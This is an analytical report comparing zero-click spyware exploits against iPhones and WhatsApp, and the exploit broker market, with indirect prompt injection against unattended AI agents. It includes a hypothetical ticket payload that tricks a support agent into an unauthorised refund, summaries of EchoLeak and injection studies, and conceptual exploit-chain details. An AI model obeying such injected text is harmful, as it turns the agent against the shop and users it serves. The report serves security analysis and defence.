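# Zero-click phone exploits and their market as a precedent for attacks on unattended AI agents

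## What makes an attack zero-click, on a phone or on an AI agent?

A zero-click attack takes over a device or program without having to prompt the victim to do anything. In the best-known examples, a phone's software processes an incoming message, and spyware begins copying the owner's conversations even though the owner has opened nothing. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read data and take actions such as sending email or making payments, are vulnerable to a related kind of attack. Some agents read messages from strangers with no person present, and text in such a message can redirect what the agent does. Security researchers borrowed the term "zero-click" from phone attacks to describe these attacks, and they have used it for situations that differ in how much a user has to do.

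### Flaws, exploits and clicks

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, such as an arithmetic error in the code iPhones use to read PDF files. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. The Israeli company NSO Group built an exploit for the iPhone error and disguised it as an ordinary GIF image. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) found the exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and described it in *FORCEDENTRY*, which is also the name they gave it.

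A zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. The iPhone error was a zero-day until 13 September 2021, when Apple released an update. After that, the exploit could work only on phones without the update. Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends only on whether a fix has been issued, so an attack that needs a click may also rely on zero-days.

One exploit is seldom enough to control a whole phone. Phones confine each app to a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data, and spyware needs the highest level of privilege on the device to read everything. Attackers therefore use an exploit chain, several exploits in sequence. *Buying Spying* (2024), a study of the spyware industry by Google's Threat Analysis Group, describes the usual order: the first exploit runs the attacker's code inside an app, another breaks out of the sandbox, and a last one raises the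 code's privileges until it can install the spyware. Such a chain often includes three or four zero-days. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an exploit chain, which it called BLASTPASS, being used to deliver NSO's Pegasus spyware to the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation.

A one-click attack needs one action by the victim, usually opening a link. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) traces the infection of the journalist Teixeira Cândido's iPhone to 4 May 2024, when he appears to have opened one of the links in a series of messages. The link installed Predator, spyware from the company Intellexa. Attackers still use this method. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link over WhatsApp that Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) attributes to Predator.

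A zero-click attack does not need the victim to click a link. Staff of Centro Prodh, a human rights organisation in Mexico City, have been targeted both with and without links. In 2017 its director, Santiago Aguirre, found two text messages with malicious links on his phone, one from a person posing as his student and one from a person who claimed that the police had arrested his brother. Citizen Lab confirmed that the links were used to install Pegasus. Attackers used Pegasus against Aguirre and a colleague again in 2022, this time without a lure or any action by the victims, according to Google's researchers.

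This is possible because a phone processes a message before anyone sees it. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero research team, showed that the iPhone's iMessage app passed incoming image files to the flawed code well before displaying the message. Never opening links therefore doesn't protect the phone's owner against this kind of attack. Beer and Groß called the zero-click exploit "a weapon against which there is no defense", which is true for the owner, though Apple was able to fix the code and did so.

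### Who makes, sells and uses exploits

The person who finds a flaw, the company that buys the exploit and the official who uses it against a journalist are usually separate parties. Google's researchers divide the trade into four groups. Independent researchers find flaws and write exploits. They can report a flaw to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell an exploit to somebody who will use it. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them. The blog post that accompanied Google's *Buying Spying* describes the customers of brokers and other suppliers as "often, but not always, governments". Some brokers advertise offer prices, the most they publicly say they will pay, but actual sale prices can differ.

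Spyware companies form another group. They sell governments phone surveillance software known as mercenary spyware, such as NSO's Pegasus and Paragon's Graphite. NSO writes exploits itself, and many companies buy exploits to supplement their own. The spyware is sold as part of a complete service. In a leaked offer, Intellexa promised the ability to infect up to ten phones at the same time, a system for sorting the stolen data, a maintenance plan and training for the customer's staff. The government customer then selects the target, sends the message and operates the spyware.

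In early 2024, Google was tracking about 40 spyware companies. It attributed to them 35 of the 72 zero-day exploits known to have hit its own products since mid-2014, and it regards the 35 as a lower bound. Their share was similar in 2025, when Google linked 18 of 42 zero-days to spyware companies and 15 to state espionage groups, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026), a news report on the company's later figures. That was the first year in which Google linked more zero-days to the companies than to the state groups. The demand for phone exploits thus comes largely from firms that can spread the cost of an exploit chain over several customers.

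### How text redirects an agent

An attack on an AI agent can work without any of this machinery. Suppose a shop sells lamps online and runs a support agent that reads incoming tickets, looks up orders and can issue refunds. For each ticket, the agent's language model receives one long text containing the shop's instructions (refund damaged goods, never more than 200 dollars, only to the card used for the purchase), the order record and the customer's message. Robylon, a company that sells support software, describes a real email agent's input in much the same way, and points out that nothing in it marks one part as data and another as instructions.

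Now an attacker opens a ticket complaining about a broken lamp. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph saying that the refund policy changed this morning, that the limit no longer applies and that the agent should send $900 to a new card. If the agent complies, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads and the system follows them instead of its user's. The added paragraph is the injection payload. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that in a direct injection, by contrast, the attacker types instructions straight into the model's input.

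Telephone switches once had a similar weakness. They took commands over the same line that carried callers' voices, so a person could control them by whistling into the receiver, until engineers moved the commands to a separate channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) groups prompt injection with this weakness and with the buffer overflow, in which an overlong piece of data spills into memory where the computer treats it as commands. NSO's iPhone exploit also depended on writing past the end of a buffer, so on this view it and the fraudulent ticket both exploit a failure to keep data separate from commands.

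Attacks on phones and on AI agents differ in how well they can be fixed. A database or a processor handles data and instructions differently, and a good fix enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can persuade to act on their behalf. The lamp shop's agent fits this description closely because it can issue refunds and the person writing a ticket cannot.

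A payload also does not have to look like a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that statement is true, which the agent cannot determine from the text alone. To test detection software, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act. Two of Meta's programs for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

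They also gave the emails to a model whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases where the email claimed authority and in 49.8% where it did not. The false claim therefore made little difference, and the model mostly failed by ignoring the user's limits. A version of the same model specially trained to resist injection replied more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases. Newer models may follow such limits better, but when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a program revise its emails to make the forbidden action seem appropriate, it succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant on which fixed attacks had worked in under 1% of attempts.

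A strict fix would stop the lamp shop's agent from doing its job. David C cites a rule, which came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, the agent would lose its refund tool whenever it read a ticket, but the shop installed it to pay refunds on the word of strangers.

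### What the user still has to do

The shop can involve a person at some point between receiving the ticket and paying out the money. The kind of attack the payload makes possible depends on where in that process the person is involved.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only summarises tickets for a clerk. The attacker's payload makes the summary recommend an urgent refund and include a link to "photographs of the damage". This is a one-click attack because nothing happens until the clerk clicks, although the link reaches the clerk through the shop's own software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 that Barracuda, a security company, had found real emails that work this way. Hidden text in the emails could make an assistant present a fraudulent message as legitimate or urgent, making its reader more likely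 to click the link.

An agent can also persuade its user to authorise what an attacker wants. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller who knew nothing about the buyer planted general directions in its product information. An assistant running on GPT-5 then combined those directions with what it knew about its user. Compared with neutral product information, this raised the share of cases in which the user authorised the seller's choice by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. All the users were language models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real people would give in, but they are a reason not to rely on a required click to stop an attack.

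Suppose instead that the clerk asks the agent an ordinary question, such as which refunds are outstanding, and that the agent may act on what it finds. While answering, it retrieves the attacker's ticket and follows the payload. The clerk has clicked nothing and done nothing the attacker suggested, but the attack would not have run without the question. Many attacks that researchers call zero-click have this form. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) applies the term to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and its diagram of the attack includes a step where the user asks Copilot for information. (An earlier variant ended in a link and also needed a click.) The email test in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks, also begins with a user typing "check the recent 5 emails and reply".

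In the last arrangement, no clerk is on duty. A ticket arrives at three in the morning and starts the agent, which reads the payload and sends the money. An unattended agent is one that an event starts and that acts with no person watching. *Is Your AI Assistant Working for You or for a Hacker?* (Kuang, 2026) describes the commercial appeal of such a system, which watches an inbox and triggers the right workflow while nobody touches a keyboard. Attacks on these agents are also called "zero-click", as in *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (The Daily Perspective, 2026), which uses the term for attacks on autonomous agents "requiring no user interaction".

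Both uses of "zero-click" are defensible. If it means that the attack doesn't prompt the user to do anything, an attack triggered by the clerk's innocent question still qualifies. Google's definition for phones is stricter and allows no interaction from the targeted user at all. The two definitions cover the same attacks on a phone that receives a malicious iMessage, because the phone processes the message whether or not its owner is awake. They differ for an assistant that reads its mail only when somebody asks. Only an unattended agent can be attacked as the phone can, without any interaction from its user.

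An attacker who depends on a user's question has to wait for one and guess its subject. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that the discoverers of the Copilot attack filled their email with passages on likely topics such as staff induction and leave, each followed by the same instructions, so that some ordinary query would retrieve it. The person who reads the answer may also notice that it looks odd. With an unattended agent, the attacker chooses when to attack. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine a payload through failed attempts, and the lamp shop's agent makes this easy. The attacker sends a ticket, sees whether a refund arrives, and changes the wording of the next one. Nobody will interrupt these attempts unless someone at the shop checks the logs.

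Exploit brokers publicly offer more for phone exploits that need no click than for those that need one. A buyer who pays more gets an attack that the victim has no chance to refuse. A payload that works on an unattended AI agent gives the attacker the same advantage, but it consists of ordinary sentences, and writing it takes none of the work on memory and processors that goes into an exploit chain. It is therefore unclear whether the premium for zero-click phone exploits indicates how much attackers will spend on injection payloads that need no user action.

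## How did the iMessage and WhatsApp zero-click attacks work?

Investigators have reconstructed several of the zero-click attacks that spyware companies built against WhatsApp and iMessage. One used an oversized piece of call data, and another simulated a small computer using the drawing commands in an image file. All of them entered through software that processes data from strangers before the phone's owner does anything.

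### The unanswered WhatsApp call

In the spring of 2019, attackers used WhatsApp calls to install Pegasus, even if nobody answered. They exploited a flaw catalogued publicly as CVE-2019-3568. Two phones setting up a call exchange control packets, short technical messages about the connection, and the receiving app processes some of them before anyone picks up. According to a security notice from Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, a specially made series of these packets could overflow a buffer, memory that a program reserves for data of an expected size.

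The security company Check Point compared WhatsApp before and after Facebook's fix in May 2019. The new version had a check at the start of the function that handles control packets, which rejected any longer than 1,480 bytes. Check Point also confirmed that this function ran before anyone answered the call.

WhatsApp sued NSO that October and said in its complaint that the attackers had disguised their code as call settings so that WhatsApp's servers would carry it to the target. Because the calls passed through those servers, WhatsApp could count about 1,400 devices targeted over roughly twelve days from 29 April. Citizen Lab, which helped with the investigation, identified more than 100 of the targets as human rights defenders and journalists in at least 20 countries.

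### FORCEDENTRY: a computer made of drawing commands

The iMessage attack of 2021 is much better understood because Citizen Lab recovered the exploit and gave Google a sample. An attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple ID username to use it. Beer and Groß worked out what happened after the message arrived.

The iMessage attack got in through a feature that made animated GIFs loop forever instead of playing once. A GIF stores its number of repeats in one field, so the app only needed to copy the file and change that field. Beer and Groß think Apple's programmers meant to do this, but the function they called decoded the whole picture and drew it again as a new GIF. Apple's image library also ignores a file's name and guesses the format from its contents, so a file ending in ".gif" could be in any of more than 20 formats, some of them obscure. This probably exposed hundreds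 of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send a message.

The decoding also took place outside BlastDoor, an especially strict sandbox for incoming iMessages. Apple had built BlastDoor so that an attacker who took over the software inside it could reach very little else, but the function that made GIFs loop ran in a process with looser limits.

NSO's file was really a PDF containing an image in a format called JBIG2. The format dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce, and office scanners used it to make very small files. It handles only black and white pixels and saves space by exploiting repetition. A scanned page of English contains the letter "e" hundreds of times, so the file stores the shape of one "e" and a list of the places where it belongs. Scanned letters differ slightly, so the file can also store a correction, a map of the pixels where a particular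 "e" differs from the stored one. The decoder applies the correction with simple logic operations such as XOR, which flips a pixel wherever the map contains a 1. A JBIG2 image is therefore a series of commands, called segments, that the decoder carries out in order. Apple had taken its JBIG2 decoder from Xpdf, a PDF program with freely available source code.

The decoder had a bug in how it counted shapes. Before drawing a region of text, it added up the stored shapes that the region might use, to reserve enough memory for a list of them. It kept the total in a 32-bit number, which cannot go above 4,294,967,295. Adding one more takes the number back to zero, much as an old car's mileage counter goes from 999,999 to zero. This is called an integer overflow. NSO's file referred to so many shapes that the total wrapped round to a small number, so the decoder reserved too small a buffer. It then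 went through the shapes again and wrote an entry for every one.

If nothing had stopped it, the decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed. NSO's programmers had arranged the phone's memory so that the first entries past the end of the buffer landed on the decoder's list of segments. The decoder checks that list before it copies each group of shapes, so once the list was damaged, it found no more groups to copy and stopped writing. Just before it stopped, exactly three more entries landed on the record that describes the page and changed the page's height to an enormous number. The decoder uses the height to keep its drawing on the page, so later commands in the file could now draw far outside it. By drawing over the page's record, the attackers could control where those commands drew.

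The attackers still did not know which memory addresses to target, because the layout of an iPhone's memory varies, so the exploit had to search the memory and do arithmetic. An attacker targeting a web browser can write that part in JavaScript, which browsers already run, but an image decoder has no such language and goes through the file only once. NSO used the correction commands instead. An XOR with 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. An AND followed by this XOR makes a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. NSO's file used more than 70,000 segment commands to build a small computer with registers for holding values, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. This computer searched the phone's memory, did the calculations and started the next exploit, which broke out of the sandbox.

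Beer and Groß judged the iMessage exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. Once the count was wrong, the image decoder applied its usual logic operations to bits that were not part of a picture.

### BLASTPASS: one misplaced value

NSO returned to iMessage in 2023 with BLASTPASS, an exploit that used another compressed image. It worked on iPhones running iOS 16.6, then the latest version, until Apple issued an urgent update on 7 September. Beer studied sample files and the crash logs of failed attacks, which he obtained together with Amnesty International's Security Lab. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, he reports that he was "completely wrong" in guessing that he would find a second computer made of drawing commands.

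The attackers sent a pass, the type of file that holds a boarding card or ticket in the iPhone's Wallet app. The images in a pass should be PNGs, but in the sample, "logo.png" was a WebP image. Lossless WebP uses Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common values, and the decoder turns each set of codes into a lookup table. The decoder reserved enough memory for the tables that valid codes can produce, but it checked whether the codes were valid only after building the table. Invalid codes could therefore produce a table that ran past the end of that memory.

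This let NSO write only one four-byte value, 88 bytes past the end of the reserved memory, before the decoder detected the problem within a few lines of code and stopped reading the image. NSO had almost no choice about what the value was.

The attackers made the overflow useful by controlling what lay in the memory it overwrote. The image data took up about one kilobyte of a 5.5-megabyte file. Nearly all the rest was in a field where camera makers can store their own notes. When Beer loaded this field's contents on a Mac, the computer reserved memory nearly half a million times, for almost a gigabyte in total. This technique is called heap grooming, and exploit writers use it to fill memory with blocks of chosen sizes until the block they want to damage sits beside the one that overflows. In Beer's tests the overflowing table always ended at the edge of an eight-megabyte region, which suggested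 that the target was the phone's record of how it was using its memory.

An exploit like this is fragile. The grooming seemed to work only on a narrow range of iOS versions, and Beer, who did not have an exactly matching phone, could only produce crashes. The attackers also appear to have generated and signed a new pass for every attempt. A supplier therefore has to keep adapting the exploit and run the servers that produce it, which is one reason customers buy a service rather than a file.

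iMessage accepts WebP images directly, and researchers disagreed about why NSO had used a pass instead. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, suggested that the pass moved the image out of BlastDoor, as the false GIF had done two years earlier. Beer's evidence mostly contradicts this. In his samples and in the first crash logs, the phone decoded the image inside BlastDoor. BlastDoor's function for passes, though meant to be secure, was more lenient than Apple's ordinary code. The sample lacked several required files, so the ordinary code rejected it, but BlastDoor's function tried to display it anyway. In late 2024, however, Beer received logs that strongly indicated a second route through the main messaging process, outside BlastDoor. The attacks in those logs took place in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix, so NSO's customers evidently still expected to find phones without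 the update.

### Graphite on Android and iPhone

Like NSO's spyware, Paragon's Graphite can infect a phone without a click. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people, including journalists and members of civil society groups, that someone had targeted them with it. Citizen Lab's first report on Paragon, *Virtue or Vice?*, described the attack that March. The attacker added the target to a WhatsApp group and posted a PDF there. The phone processed the PDF automatically, and the exploit loaded Graphite into WhatsApp. On Android phones, the spyware then broke out of WhatsApp's sandbox and into other apps. WhatsApp blocked the attack on its servers, so users did not have to install an update, but it did not publish details of the flaw.

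Paragon's customers could also hack iPhones. On 29 April 2025, Apple warned a group of users that they had been targeted with mercenary spyware. Two of them, Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian news site Fanpage and a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous, asked Citizen Lab to examine their phones. In *Graphite Caught*, published that June, Citizen Lab reported that the anonymous journalist's phone had contacted a server it had already linked to Paragon. It also found the same iMessage account in the logs of both phones and concluded that a single Paragon customer had targeted both journalists.

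Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-43200, in February with iOS 18.3.1 but did not disclose the fix until June. It described the flaw as "a logic issue" in how the phone processed a maliciously made photo or video shared through an iCloud link. A logic issue means that code runs as written but allows something its programmers did not intend. The attacks on WhatsApp calls, JBIG2 and WebP all depended on writing outside a buffer. Apple's description of the Graphite flaw mentions no such error, which suggests that a zero-click attack can begin with a gap in a program's rules. In this way, the Graphite flaw resembles the fraudulent ticket at the lamp shop more than FORCEDENTRY does.

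### Why phones read strangers' files

A phone has to process a call before ringing and decode a picture before showing it. WhatsApp and iMessage do this immediately because users expect to see photographs when they open a conversation. They do it even for unknown senders, because people want to hear from them.

The sender also chooses which of the phone's decoders processes the file. Hardly anyone has a reason to send a JBIG2 scan over iMessage, but Apple's image library could read one, so NSO could use a format for 1990s office scanners to attack phones made two decades later. It needed a flaw in only one of more than 20 decoders. The JBIG2 and WebP decoders were both complex and came from outside Apple. Age doesn't fully explain their flaws, since WebP was fairly modern. When companies reuse the same code, a flaw in it also affects more products. Google's Chrome browser contained the same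 faulty WebP decoder, and Google had to issue its own fix five days after Apple's.

The harm a malicious image can do depends on how much the attacker can reach from the program that reads it. A decoder needs only access to one file and a place to put the result. But the processes that NSO and Paragon attacked ran on the same device as the owner's messages, microphone and camera, and further exploits removed the barriers between them. Citizen Lab's researchers say the attacker could then do anything on the phone that its user could do.

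The lamp shop's support agent is in the same position, but an attacker has less to find because the agent already acts on the meaning of what it reads. NSO had to find a counting error in a picture decoder before it could make the decoder run computations of NSO's choosing.

### Pegasus in Serbia in 2026

Zero-click attacks on iMessage continued after these fixes. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that someone used an iMessage zero-click exploit to install Pegasus on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Traces of the attack date from December 2025 and January 2026. The student learned of it from a warning Apple sent in August, about seven months later. Citizen Lab did not name the student, but European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) reports that Jelena Kontić, an activist in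 the movement, said at a press conference that she was "the first victim of Pegasus in 2026".

Citizen Lab believes that Apple had fixed the flaw "as of iOS 18.4.1". Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) dates that release to April 2025, eight months before the earliest traces. The student may have been using an old version of iOS, in which case the exploit's entry point was no longer a zero-day. But N1's *Velika afera u Srbiji*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, cites Citizen Lab's Bill Marczak as saying that Apple's updates had neutralised the spyware "in the meantime", which suggests a later fix. Citizen Lab has not explained the dates. The case is therefore solid evidence of a zero-click infection in the winter of 2025–26, but weak evidence that NSO could still break into a fully updated iPhone then.

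The student's phone was one of at least 14 that the SHARE Foundation (2026), a Serbian digital rights group, listed as targets of advanced spyware since the beginning of the year. Twelve of the owners had received a warning from Apple. By early September, investigators had confirmed an infection on only one of those twelve phones, the student's. Forensic work on the other 11 was still under way, according to Smalley (2026), in *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware*. The remaining two phones were not zero-click cases, because they contained a new version of NoviSpy, Android spyware that someone has to install with the phone in hand. The police had earlier confiscated one of the two when they brought its owner in for questioning.

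Two more names followed on 19 October, six days before Serbia's parliamentary election. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) states with high confidence in its summary that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the students, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. The summary does not name the method. Mašina's *Rektor Đokić i Tužilaštvo na meti špijunskog softvera* (2026) relays a SHARE Foundation statement that describes the attack as "0-click", but does not say which app the attackers used or when. Đokić's case is probably a second zero-click infection, but the public evidence for the method is weaker than in the student's case.

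The other person named was Rade Bajić, who had worked on a prosecution of senior officials. Apple warned him on 13 August and again on 27 August, he told the BBC in an interview that appears in Oslobođenje's *Citizen Lab* (2026). He realised what the warning might mean only when he watched the students describe theirs at a press conference on 2 September. His case counts as targeting rather than confirmed infection, because neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish with certainty whether anyone had broken into his phone, or how (The Straits Times, *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says*).

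Serbia's security agency dismissed the September findings as "trivial sensationalism", Oslobođenje reports. The forensic evidence is stronger on which spyware was used than on who used it. NSO has said that Pegasus logs every use and that the log is kept on the customer's premises. Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton argues that only such records could reliably show who ordered an attack, according to European Western Balkans.

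### How investigators find infections, and which ones they miss

Each of these attacks was discovered in one of two ways. In the first, the company whose app or phone was attacked detects it. WhatsApp could count the targets of the 2019 calls and of Paragon's PDFs because both passed through its servers. Apple warns iPhone users it believes mercenary spyware has targeted, and those warnings led to the Graphite findings and to the discovery of the Serbian student's case.

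The alternative is to examine a phone by reading its system logs and looking for leftover files and traces typical of a particular spyware family. Citizen Lab found BLASTPASS this way while checking the phone of the civil society worker in Washington. The search can take a long time even when investigators know that a phone has been infected. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues established in March 2021 that Pegasus had infected the Saudi activist's phone, but they found the FORCEDENTRY files only when they re-examined a backup of it months later. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple issued its fix within a week. The researchers estimated that NSO had been using the exploit since at least February.

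The traces on a phone are sometimes too faint to identify the spyware. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) describes attempts on two iPhones in August 2023, about a minute apart, through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. The method resembled several of NSO's exploits, but the researchers could not confirm which spyware was involved. Amnesty International later attributed the attempts to Pegasus, according to its report *Serbia* (2025), which covers two Serbian journalists who received Pegasus links in February 2025. Those links required a click and came in messages the journalists could see and report, whereas a zero-click attack leaves the owner with nothing to report. Scott-Railton maintains that ordinary users cannot reliably tell whether their phones are infected.

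He compares spyware warnings to "ants in the kitchen" because anyone who sees one should expect many more in hiding. The 2019 attack supports the comparison, and it is a rare case in which a company could count an exploit's targets. Citizen Lab could identify only about 100 of the 1,400 targets as activists or journalists. Investigators who work mainly with those groups would have had little chance of coming across most of the others.

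Failed attacks are also easier to find than successful ones. Beer's material on BLASTPASS included crash logs from failed attempts. The Saudi activist's backup held 27 copies of a small file, each of which had crashed the process that decoded images. An exploit that works the first time and then removes its traces leaves much less evidence, so the known exploits may not be NSO's best.

None of this evidence shows how many phones have been infected in total. Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation mostly examine the phones of people who have received a warning from Apple or have good reason to think a government is interested in them, so the infection rate among those phones cannot be applied to everyone else's. The confirmed cases are a minimum, because investigators may find nothing on an infected phone if the traces have gone. Apple's warnings come closest to a wider count, but the company's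 statement about those it sent on 13 August 2026, as reported by N1, gives only the number of countries (110), not the number of people.

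## How much more do brokers offer for zero-click exploits, and why?

Some exploit brokers advertise what they will pay because they buy from strangers, while a company that writes its own exploits, such as NSO, doesn't need to publish prices. When a broker lists both rates for the same phone or app, its top offer for a zero-click exploit has been 1.2 to 3 times its top offer for a one-click exploit. Brokers offer more partly because zero-click exploits are more useful to buyers, since the target can't decline the attack, and partly because they are harder to build and fewer people can build them.

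### Offer prices since 2019

The American broker Zerodium was the first company to publish a full price list for zero-days, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a 2026 study of attacks on network equipment. Zerodium changed its phone rates twice in 2019. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks* gives the January rates, and ZDNet's *Android exploits are now worth more than iOS exploits for the first time* and The Daily Swig's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* give the September rates. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, published a price list in 2019 and another with much higher payouts in 2024. Paganini's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* summarises the first list, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* covers the second. TrendAI found the 2024 phone rates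 on Crowdfense's site in April 2026.

Operation Zero sells only to the Russian government and Russian companies. It published separate zero-click and one-click rates for the messaging app Telegram in March 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Russian zero-day seller is offering up to $4 million for Telegram exploits* (2025). Apple, which isn't a broker, pays researchers to report flaws so that it can fix them. It also lists separate rates for zero-click and one-click chains, and it raised both in November 2025.

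| Date | Buyer | Target | Zero-click | One-click | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, full chain | $2 million | $1.5 million | 1.3 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, full chain | $2 million | $1 million | 2.0 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iMessage | $1.5 million | $500,000 | 3.0 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | WhatsApp | $1.5 million | $1 million | 1.5 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, full chain | $2.5 million | no rate found | – |
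| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone, full chain | $3 million | $2.5 million | 1.2 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Android, full chain | $3 million | $2 million | 1.5 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Messaging apps | $1.5 million | $1 million | 1.5 |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, full chain | $20 million (clicks not specified) | – | – |
| 2024 to April 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone, full chain | $7 million | $3.5 million | 2.0 |
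| 2024 to April 2026 | Crowdfense | Android, full chain | $5 million | $3 million | 1.7 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Full chain sent by SMS or MMS | $9 million | no rate found | – |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram | $1.5 million | $500,000 | 3.0 |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, full control | $2.5 million (clicks not specified) | – | – |
| August 2025 | A new start-up | Any smartphone | $20 million (clicks not specified) | – | – |
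| Until November 2025 | Apple | iPhone chain | $1 million | $250,000 | 4.0 |
| From November 2025 | Apple | iPhone chain | $2 million | $1 million | 2.0 |

All the figures are maximums, so where Crowdfense gives a range, such as $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone, the table uses the top of it. Crowdfense's one-click chains enter through the phone's web browser, so the difference between its zero-click and one-click prices reflects two routes into the same phone, rather than one exploit with and without a click. The premium can't be calculated for the best-known offers, Zerodium's $2.5 million for Android and the two of $20 million, because they have no one-click price to compare them with.

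Six of the ten brokers' ratios lie between 1.5 and 2. Crowdfense's premium for iPhone zero-click exploits grew from $500,000 in 2019 to $3.5 million in 2024, as its zero-click rate rose from $3 million to $7 million and its one-click rate from $2.5 million to $3.5 million. Apple halved its ratio by doubling its zero-click rate and quadrupling its one-click rate. Its announcement describes one-click attacks through the browser as "a critical entry vector for mercenary spyware", and Apple evidently wanted researchers to spend more time on them.

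The ratio of zero-click to one-click rates can change quickly. In September 2019 Zerodium kept its iPhone zero-click rate at $2 million and cut the one-click rate by a third, which raised the ratio from 1.3 to 2 in eight months. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the European Union's security team, wrongly reported that the zero-click rate had fallen by $500,000, when it had already been $2 million in January. The ratio for iMessage exploits rose more, from 1 to 3. Zerodium had been offering $1 million for an iMessage exploit whether or not it needed a click, according to Jeff Stone of the news site CyberScoop. In September it raised the zero-click rate to $1.5 million and cut the one-click rate to $500,000.

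### How far to trust an advertised price

Few exploits would earn the full advertised amount. Paganini's *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* (2019) quotes Zerodium's terms, which based payment on how popular and how secure the target software was, how reliably the exploit worked, which versions it worked on and whether it came as a full chain. Apple's payments suggest how far a typical reward can fall below the maximum. Since 2020 it has paid a little over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, or roughly $44,000 each. The largest single rewards it mentions were $500,000, half its top rate before the increase.

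Brokers also use their price lists as advertisements. In September 2023 Operation Zero raised its top offer for iPhone and Android chains from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market", SecurityWeek reported. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that the new rates might be temporary and that prices depended heavily on what was available to buy, according to Cyber Security News. CPO Magazine's simplest explanation was that the company never intended to pay anything close to the maximum. But TechCrunch suggested, according to 9to5Mac, that the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions inflate Russian prices, since many researchers cannot or will not deal with a Russian buyer.

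By March 2025, Operation Zero was offering only $2.5 million for the same kind of exploit. Phones surely did not become eight times easier to hack in eighteen months, so the $20 million was either a stunt or a response to some temporary need. The offer from a new start-up that August calls for the same caution. TechCrunch reported it, and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists the report. AI research agents did much of the work on this compilation, and its entries are only as reliable as the court records, leaked papers and news stories they cite.

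A broker may also post a high price because a customer has asked for a particular kind of exploit. TechCrunch suggests that this is why Operation Zero advertised for Telegram exploits, since Telegram is popular in both Russia and Ukraine. An anonymous source with knowledge of the market told TechCrunch that the Telegram rates were "a bit low" and that the company might resell an exploit for two or three times what it paid, perhaps to several customers. The same source doubted that the researcher would get the full amount, because the company would find some requirement that the exploit did not meet. If so, the advertised price is more than the researcher receives and less than the final customers pay in total.

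Zerodium's offers can no longer be tested. SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits* reports that Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025. It deleted its social media posts, and its website now shows only an encryption key.

### What buyers are known to have paid

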